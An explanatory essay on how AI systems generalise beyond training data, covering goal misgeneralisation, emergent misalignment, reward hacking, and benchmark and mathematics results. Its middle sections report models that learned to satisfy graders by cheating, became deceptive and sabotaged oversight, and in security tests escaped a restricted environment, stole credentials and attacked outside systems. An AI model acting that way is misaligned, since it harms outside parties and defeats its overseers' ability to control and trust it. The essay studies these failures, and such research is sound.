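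A general agent is much less plausibly using a table, because there are so many possible goals that nobody could store the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. An agent that succeeds at most of those goals must use something more compact. But for each probability, the proof needs only about n goals, where n is the depth of the goals, and a table could easily hold those. Success on that small set is therefore weak evidence of wider ability.

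Evidence about a network's internal structure has to come from looking inside it. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment with a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's internal activity represented the state of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. However, this representation describes the board's present state, and Richens and colleagues define a world model as a prediction of what happens next.

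Knowing how the world works also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Someone who knows the rules of chess can predict exactly how the board will look after any move, but may still play badly. Richens and colleagues say that an agent can learn enough about its environment from certain small sets of simple tasks to do any task there "in principle". The agent still has to find a good plan, which may take far more computation than it has.

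### How far the assumptions can be relaxed

The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. Cifuentes removed both assumptions, but for agents that choose at random, the new proof requires δ to be below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the green and red buttons would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices.

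The extension to partly hidden environments is less useful than it sounds. It applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. Moving at random is then optimal for the goals in the proof, since the agent has unlimited time and will eventually reach the right state by chance. Only its first decision is informed, and it may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities.

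Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent only on much simpler goals, each with two alternatives. For example, the robot might have to choose between having the drawer open three times in a row and having it stay shut five times in a row. If the agent never chooses at random and its δ is below one half, the error shrinks roughly as log n / n, faster than the original bound.

The assumption that an agent has a single failure rate for all goals is a more serious problem. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent can't keep the same failure rate at every goal depth if it never chooses at random and considers only its goal and the current state. Intuitively, small shortfalls compound over the steps of a long goal, as they do in a long chain of reasoning. For such agents, longer goals therefore can't make the recovered model arbitrarily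 accurate, because the failure rate δ eventually rises too.

Lu and colleagues therefore assess an agent one transition at a time. Shopping on a website may depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in and submitting the order, and wrong beliefs about other pages may do no harm. If δ is below one half for goals that test a particular transition, the error for that transition is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

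For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, this is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 from the earlier bound. But the procedure for certifying a transition checks the agent against the true probability, so engineers can use it only where they already know how the environment behaves, as in a simulator.

None of these proofs shows how to train a broadly competent agent. Richens and colleagues argue that doing so must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. The environments they study are finite and obey fixed rules, and real ones are likely to be harder. Where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, they expect agents to need to keep learning during use, at whatever speed the environment allows. In such domains, the advocates of retraining are at least partly right.

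## When skills carry over but the intended goals do not

An agent with an accurate world model can pursue many goals, including ones its designers never wanted. It can therefore fail in unfamiliar conditions either because its skills break down or because it keeps them and uses them to do the wrong thing.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that lost its skills in one new situation and, in another, kept them but pursued the wrong goal. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a simulated world full of obstacles, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it often had an expert bot as a partner, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order,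 it followed that partner competently past the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so this agent scored worse because it was competent.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The player starts at the left, must avoid monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

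Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels of *CoinRun*. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, since a player heading right often runs into the coin by accident. The trained agent's small lead may just reflect its skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

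Shah and colleagues found that their version of the agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. In the original experiment, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels put it in a random place, and more such levels helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, placing the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to do well wherever the coin was. A maze game needed more variety in training. The agent had learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been, and it relied on the corner until training placed the cheese across quite a large region.

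"Run to the end" is only a guess at what the agent had learned. Its network had two parts, one that chose actions and one that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The part that chose actions had apparently learned to move right, while the part that estimated reward had learned to associate the wall with reward.

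### What the training reward leaves open

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a system keeps its skills outside its training distribution but behaves as if it were pursuing a goal other than the intended one. Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its path must be more probable if it is heading for some goal than if it is following a fixed set of reactions. They tested the second condition on simple artificial paths through a grid. The estimated probability that the path was goal-directed was above 99.9% for one that led to the goal's old position and about 7% for one that wandered aimlessly. Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, for instance after a little fine-tuning. Neither definition requires the network to contain a representation of its goal.

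CoinRun's reward was specified correctly, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin. But on every training level, a run that reaches the end also reaches the coin. An agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right therefore earn the same reward, and no amount of training on such levels can separate them. Which behaviour the agent learns depends on its inductive bias, as it does when a classifier learns a shortcut. Running right was probably easier to learn.

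A few training levels that separate the two goals may not be enough to teach the intended one either. Suppose the reward on each level is between 0 and 1, and the coin lies away from the end in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always runs to the end then loses at most α on average compared with the best possible agent. Real training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that if α ≤ ε, training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. If the goals conflict in a share β of the levels met in use, and pursuing the wrong one reduces the reward by more than C in each, the agent's average reward is more than βC below the best possible. With α = 0.005, β = 1 and C = 0.4, the average loss is at most 0.005 in training but more than 0.4 in use.

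This theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible. In the researchers' experiments with small maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal when conflicts were rare. In two of the games, agents learned the intended goal only once about 10% of the training levels contained a conflict. In the third, about 1% was enough.

Their remedy changes what training minimises:

minimise over π: max over θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)],

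where V(π, θ) is the average reward of policy π on level θ and V*(θ) is the best possible, so the bracket is the policy's regret. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin lies away from the end, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will find such levels and train on them more often. An agent within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the levels. Like group DRO, the method protects the worst case, but nobody has to label the groups in advance.

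The method worked with rarer conflicts between goals than ordinary training needed. In one game, it worked when 1% of levels contained a conflict, while ordinary training needed 10%. It did worse than ordinary training in another game, where the program had to estimate the best possible reward from experience and got it wrong. The method also assumes that developers can generate levels where the goals conflict and that the reward is correct on them. This may be possible for mazes in a simulator, but it is harder for an assistant that answers questions about anything.

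### From insecure code to unrelated questions

Language models have a related problem. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives praise for dictators and recommendations of crime as examples.

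Their controls showed that code as such was not the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the same flawed code appeared as material for a security course, which left the answers nearly identical but changed the apparent intention behind them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, then asked it 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example,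 the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

Rates of misalignment depend heavily on the model, the data and the scoring. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a rate of 27.7% in its main experiment. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a model with 14 billion parameters reached 40%. In their own mixtures of good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but code required 75% bad answers. Some of the measured misalignment may also predate the fine-tuning. A version of GPT-4o without safety training scored 7% beforehand.

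*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups emergent misalignment with goal misgeneralisation as forms of unintended generalisation. One difference is that CoinRun's reward was correct, while the training answers in the emergent misalignment experiments were bad. Training was ambiguous in both cases. The coding examples, for instance, fit both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broad rule "harm the user", which differ only on questions that the training data don't contain.

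### Why the model might learn the broad rule

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer.

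They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens its tendency to imitate villains, who are more likely to give such answers, so the model also behaves like a villain in other ways. This would also explain the security-course control, since a teacher who shows students flawed code isn't a villain.

Reinforcement learning (RL) gave similar results. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, it became misaligned, and references to a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its chain of thought. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so the broad pattern of misalignment was probably already in the model.

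*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this idea by changing the model's internal activity. It identified a small set of directions in that activity that existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of training data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

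Other results make the effect look less robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but the effect was very sensitive to minor properties of the data, and there was only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models became misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code, but stopping at step 8 preserved their performance on the task without the misalignment, so a model can evidently learn the narrow task first. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still calls it an open question why the misalignment spreads so broadly, because nobody has been able to test the rival explanations against each other.

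### When cheating earns the reward

Bad examples can also arise without anyone writing them. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing it as intended. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to reward hack on coding tasks during RL went on to misbehave in unrelated situations (summarised in Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Wang and colleagues had earlier found a milder effect in models that cheated on coding problems. These models scored zero on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

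In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale at Anthropic. They trained a Claude Opus-sized model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The model before this training never made such attacks. When a test had no clear grader to satisfy, the trained model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation.

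The reward was faulty and favoured cheating, so this isn't a pure case of goal misgeneralisation. But nobody had rewarded the model for attacking other companies' systems. Its behaviour fits the goal of satisfying whatever does the grading, and its chain of thought also suggested that goal. OpenAI describes a similar pattern in training checkpoints of several frontier models, which reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. During training, such a model can be hard to tell from one that simply does the task well.

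Inoculation prompting is a countermeasure that resembles the security-course control. Developers explicitly request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request. Anthropic noted in 2025 that the technique can prevent emergent misalignment, but that effective prompts may be difficult to choose in advance.

### How clean data can strengthen bad data

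Adding clean examples to training data sometimes strengthens the effect of bad ones instead of diluting it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show this with a harmless trait. They fine-tuned a small model on 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from a user called Michael and all answered with American bird names that had long been out of use. When Michael then asked about other subjects, the model answered like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else.

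In the first data set, the old names always came with both a question about birds and the name Michael. Clarke and colleagues propose that training links the old style mainly to the bird questions, so other subjects are unaffected. The added examples contain bird questions without the old style, which leaves the name Michael as the cue, and that name can appear in any conversation.

The same thing happened with examples of cheating under an inoculation prompt. Training on these examples alone left the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt at 6.7%, about the same as before training. Mixing them with clean examples raised the rate to 15.7% but did not affect answers under an ordinary prompt. A developer who tests a suspect data set by itself may therefore wrongly conclude that it would be harmless in a larger mixture. Contrast between examples helped in CoinRun by separating the coin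 from the end of the level, but here it gave the model a hidden condition for misbehaving.

### Whether good conduct spreads too

Narrow training can also spread the behaviour that designers want. In CoinRun, an agent trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. For language models, the main evidence is the "emergent re-alignment" reported by Wang and colleagues. They took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct answers, for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% after training on secure code, and to 0.5% after training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code.

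However, on a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had suppressed the broad misbehaviour better than it had suppressed the original coding habit. *An Emergent Mirage* at first found equally quick recoveries, then traced them largely to differences in answer length.

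GPT-4o had also behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so these experiments restored good behaviour that the model had already learned, which is probably easier than teaching it for the first time. Good examples do not always help, either. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and fine-tuned it on harmless answers written by people. One of its existing harmful habits got worse.

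### Predicting which way a model will generalise

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of goal misgeneralisation doesn't predict which goal a system will learn, only that more than one is possible. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to go further in a toy setting. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to reach a second object. Afterwards, they let each agent choose between two objects, in 276 different pairings.

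The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. The researchers scored each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairings held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, and swapping the stages could change the result considerably. A simple simulation of how an agent comes to value each feature during training predicted much of this from the training history alone.

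It isn't clear how far such regularities extend, even among mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape in that experiment. Nobody can list the features that might matter for a language model.

Knowing what an agent believes about the world would help, but the theorems that recover a world model from an agent's choices assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards.

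Internal measurements may give some warning. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the feature for dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the data were bad, while the misalignment tests still detected nothing. But the researchers already knew what kind of misconduct to look for and compared a model before and after a short period of training. Developers of new models usually have neither advantage. Anthropic's models made unauthorised attacks during security tests in 2026, and the company said afterwards that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours.

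## How far current systems go beyond their training data

Since outsiders can't search the training data of the leading language models, testers have to choose questions that the data are unlikely to cover.

### Testing without seeing the training data

One way to test whether a model can go beyond its training data is to give it problems published after its training ended. LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from recent programming contests. A model whose training ended before a contest can't have memorised its solutions. But a new problem may need the same technique as many older ones, and later models may have trained on it.

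Testers can also alter known questions. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) changes the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, which catches models that have memorised the original answers but not models trained on thousands of problems of the same type. Changing a condition that affects the answer reveals more. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) sorted the wrong answers that 18 recent models gave to easy questions. In about 8% of them, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed, or had accepted a false premise.

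Private tests keep the questions off the web, although testers still have to send them to any model that runs only on its developer's computers. Private questions can also closely resemble the public examples. New environments, such as games with unknown rules, test generalisation more strictly because the system has to work out during the test what it is supposed to do.

All four methods share a weakness. A developer who knows what type of test to expect can train for it without seeing any of the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3* how a model can invent and solve similar tasks, have a program check the solutions, and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of tasks. shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that a description of a test is now enough to train for it, so even tests with regularly updated questions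 are easy to beat unless they change unpredictably.

A model that trains like this and then solves the private questions has still generalised from some puzzles to others, as the regression transformers did from some tasks to others. The result doesn't show how the model would handle a type of puzzle that its developers hadn't been told about. There was the same doubt about CLIP's skill with sketches, because its training data included drawings.

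### Puzzles that are easy for people

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and the rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and containment. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires more steps of reasoning. People spend an average of about 30 seconds on a task in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds on one in ARC-AGI-2.

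ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked at whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

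If a typical successful human player needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is roughly

(h / a)².

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. The official test stops a system once it has taken five times as many actions as the person, so one that finished every level just within the limit would score about 4%. The designers could keep a game if as few as two of the ten people who tried it finished it, so the claim that people can solve all the games does not mean that most people can solve each one.

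*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reports the first results for version 2. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports the results for September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Model | Version 2 | Version 3, standard set-up | Version 3, adapted set-up |
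|---|---|---|---|
| o3, May 2025 | 3% | – | – |
| Best of four leading models, March 2026 | – | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | – | 79% | – |

Between moves, the standard set-up keeps only the notes the model writes, while the adapted set-up also keeps its hidden reasoning. At the same "high" level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one. Much of its shortfall therefore came from losing its earlier reasoning.

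Preserving a model's reasoning would be useful in many other tasks, but hand-written strategies for particular games are less general. In the spring, one game-specific aid raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

### What the speed of progress implies

A rise from below 1% to above 70% in eight months shows that a low score on a new test is poor evidence of a lasting limit. The scoring rule makes the rise look steeper, because a system that cuts its actions from five times the human number to the human number multiplies its score by 25. Even so, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it did this by writing each game's mechanics as compact logical rules and planning with them.

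Progress would also be this fast if developers had trained for the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with the first two versions of ARC-AGI. In one check, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC-AGI does. The model had evidently learned a lot from ARC-AGI data. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they trained their autumn 2026 models on imitations of the new games.

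Leaked test questions are less likely to explain high scores in the ARC Prize contest, where programs run without internet access on questions their makers have not seen. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning score on the private version 2 tasks rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and the winner on version 3 scored 72.56%. However, these programs were built for the contest, so their scores are better evidence of the effectiveness of targeted development than of the abilities of general-purpose models.

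*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that learns during a game. Its agents, which are based on an open language model, try short series of actions and record in files which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. The system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training its parameters on the test games.

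Models had to discover the rules of each private game by playing it, whatever they had practised on beforehand. High scores on version 3 are therefore good evidence of in-context learning, over a wider range of rules than earlier agents such as AdA had to handle. It is unknown how much wider the range could be before the models failed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive but said the key question was how robustly it can build models of a game. Marcus expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

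Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports a harsher criticism from independent researchers, who say that Astra's record scores depend on heavy optimisation of its prompts. That is hard to reconcile with Astra's score of 62.7% on the standard set-up, because the ARC Prize Foundation had committed to using the same short prompt for every model.

### Open problems in mathematics

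The answer to an open mathematical problem cannot be in a system's training data, because nobody has found it yet. In 2026, AI systems solved many such problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

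OpenAI released the largest single batch of results on 6 October. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

Occasionally an "open" problem turns out to have an old solution that few people knew about. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some of these had been solved years earlier. A model that finds such a solution has retrieved it, but retrieving an overlooked solution can't explain results on problems as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, because specialists have followed them closely for generations.

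Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by trying many cases, made up 21% of OpenAI's 372 results, so models also can't have relied mainly on searching for them. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples accounted for a fifth of AI solutions and a quarter of human ones over the past decade.

The parts of a new proof are often familiar. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how changing systems behave in the long run. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding this trick, along with two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative".

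Another of the October results was a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The 199-page paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Such proofs recombine known results, but finding a useful combination is hard. If a field has 10,000 known results and a proof needs the right ten, there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose them, so trying combinations at random would never work. A system that finds the right ones for a problem nobody has solved must have learned something about which results are worth combining, and that knowledge has to carry over to a new case. This compositional generalisation is much more demanding than putting a new verb into a SCAN command. Human proofs mostly recombine known results too, and Sauer remarks that mathematicians commonly have just a few tricks that they apply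 again and again.

A stricter test would be whether a model can introduce a concept that isn't a combination of existing ones. Mathematicians disagree about what counts as such a concept, so the new proofs don't settle whether models can do this. Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" on the originality of the proof of the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, and expects that mathematicians who understood them would find many new uses for them.

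Search also contributed, though the amount seems modest. Each October result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying the tokens needed to solve ten problems in August would have cost about $2,000 in total.

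The model produced nothing publishable on more than 3,600 of the problems it was given. Comparing these with the problems it solved could show roughly how far it can go beyond known methods, for example if the solved problems mostly needed techniques from neighbouring papers and the unsolved ones did not. But OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten proofs, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

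The proofs also do not show how well models generalise outside mathematics, which has an enormous written literature and an exact way to check answers. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that reasoning models can automate any domain where the underlying model contains enough relevant knowledge and a program can verify the results, which would make mathematics close to the best case.

### Easy questions and paid work

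*Humanity's First Exam* tests the opposite end of the range. Its 544 questions include counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions come in groups of four, each made up of an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but need the same skill.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues counted a group of four questions as passed only if the model answered each one correctly on all four tries, the average fell to 85.8%. Some fall is inevitable, because one wrong answer out of sixteen fails the group. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would pass only about 61% of the groups. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got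 wrong every time and half from questions it got right on only some tries.

The models found the variants about as hard as the originals, which were also new, so the failures don't seem to come mainly from reliance on memorised wording. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to help with these. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Images of everyday objects are surely common in the training data, so broad coverage of a domain doesn't guarantee reliable performance in it, even on tasks that people find easy.

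These figures are a poor guide to how often models fail in normal use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final test, but nobody asked them to answer each question and its variants four times. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, where models often made mistakes.

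The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

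A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence that progress extends beyond puzzles and proofs, since no program can fully check whether a client would accept a design. Yet the best system still did worse than the professional on nearly three in five freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra, which had almost perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted set-up, fell short on about four in five. Unreliability on easy steps may explain part of this gap, because a project takes many steps and a single bad one can spoil it. Unfamiliar demands may explain the rest, but the overall score can't separate the two.

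### Two explanations of the same results

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks models generalise much worse than people. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared a model to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after practising for 10,000 hours. He said another student, who does well after only 100 hours, would probably have the better career. He also suggested that developers choose some training environments with public tests in mind, which would make models look better on tests than in use.

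On this view, scores rise mainly because training increasingly covers what people test. The view explains why models that had made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2 scored almost nothing when ARC-AGI-3 appeared, and why they caught up within months. It also fits the fact that models do better at mathematics, where developers can easily generate and check practice problems, than at freelance work.

shash42 thinks that the argument goes wrong by treating generalisation as something a model either has or lacks. It is "a continuous spectrum", which depends on how far a request is from the training data and how much the model has practised on nearby ones. By this standard, models already generalise on many requests outside their training distribution, such as new programming tasks that combine familiar ones. People are uneven too, since they cope easily with changes in their physical surroundings but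 find new mathematics hard.

If generalisation is a matter of degree, it can increase, and the results of 2026 are consistent with such an increase. Models went from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis in about 16 months, and training on a wider range of problems seems unlikely by itself to explain proofs that no one had been able to write.

The two views are closer than they sound. Sutskever is comparing models with people, and a model can improve a great deal while still needing far more practice than a person. shash42 also accepts that people's wishes vary and change too much for any training programme to cover them, and suggests that this is probably what Sutskever meant. They still disagree about how much of each new ability models would have if developers had not trained them for anything like it.

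### Evidence that would tell them apart

The most direct evidence would be new models' scores on types of test that their developers could not have known about. If models improve mainly because their training data covers more, they should score near the bottom on each new type of test, however well they do on the old ones. If they are getting better at generalising, their first scores should rise from one new type to the next. So far, results from the ARC-AGI series give some support to the first prediction. o3 scored 3% on version 2 soon after it appeared, and the best models scored less than 1% on version 3. But version 3 required exploration as well as reasoning, and its scoring was much harsher. A fair comparison would need several unrelated tests, all scored in the same way and kept secret until they were used.

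Developers could also remove a whole domain from training, as researchers did with drawings for CLIP. For example, they could leave out every puzzle and game, then test the model on ARC-AGI-3. For a leading model, this would require a second enormous training run. It would need less compute to keep the pretraining data unchanged, restrict reinforcement learning to mathematics, and measure any improvement in law or design. Published reinforcement learning experiments have mostly tested much smaller changes.

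Sutskever's comparison concerns practice, so it would help to measure how many examples a system needs to learn a new skill. This is easiest when the training data are small and public. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, including the solved examples that come with the test puzzles. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Its abilities came entirely from those training puzzles and its inductive bias. For a general-purpose model, researchers could invent a skill, such as writing in a made-up notation, and count how many examples each new generation needs to match a person given the same lessons.

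AI companies could partly measure how far their models go beyond their training data, because they know roughly when each type of task entered that data and they keep earlier versions of their models. Comparing scores from just before and just after a type of task was added would show how much of an ability came from practice on that type of task and how much the model had without it.
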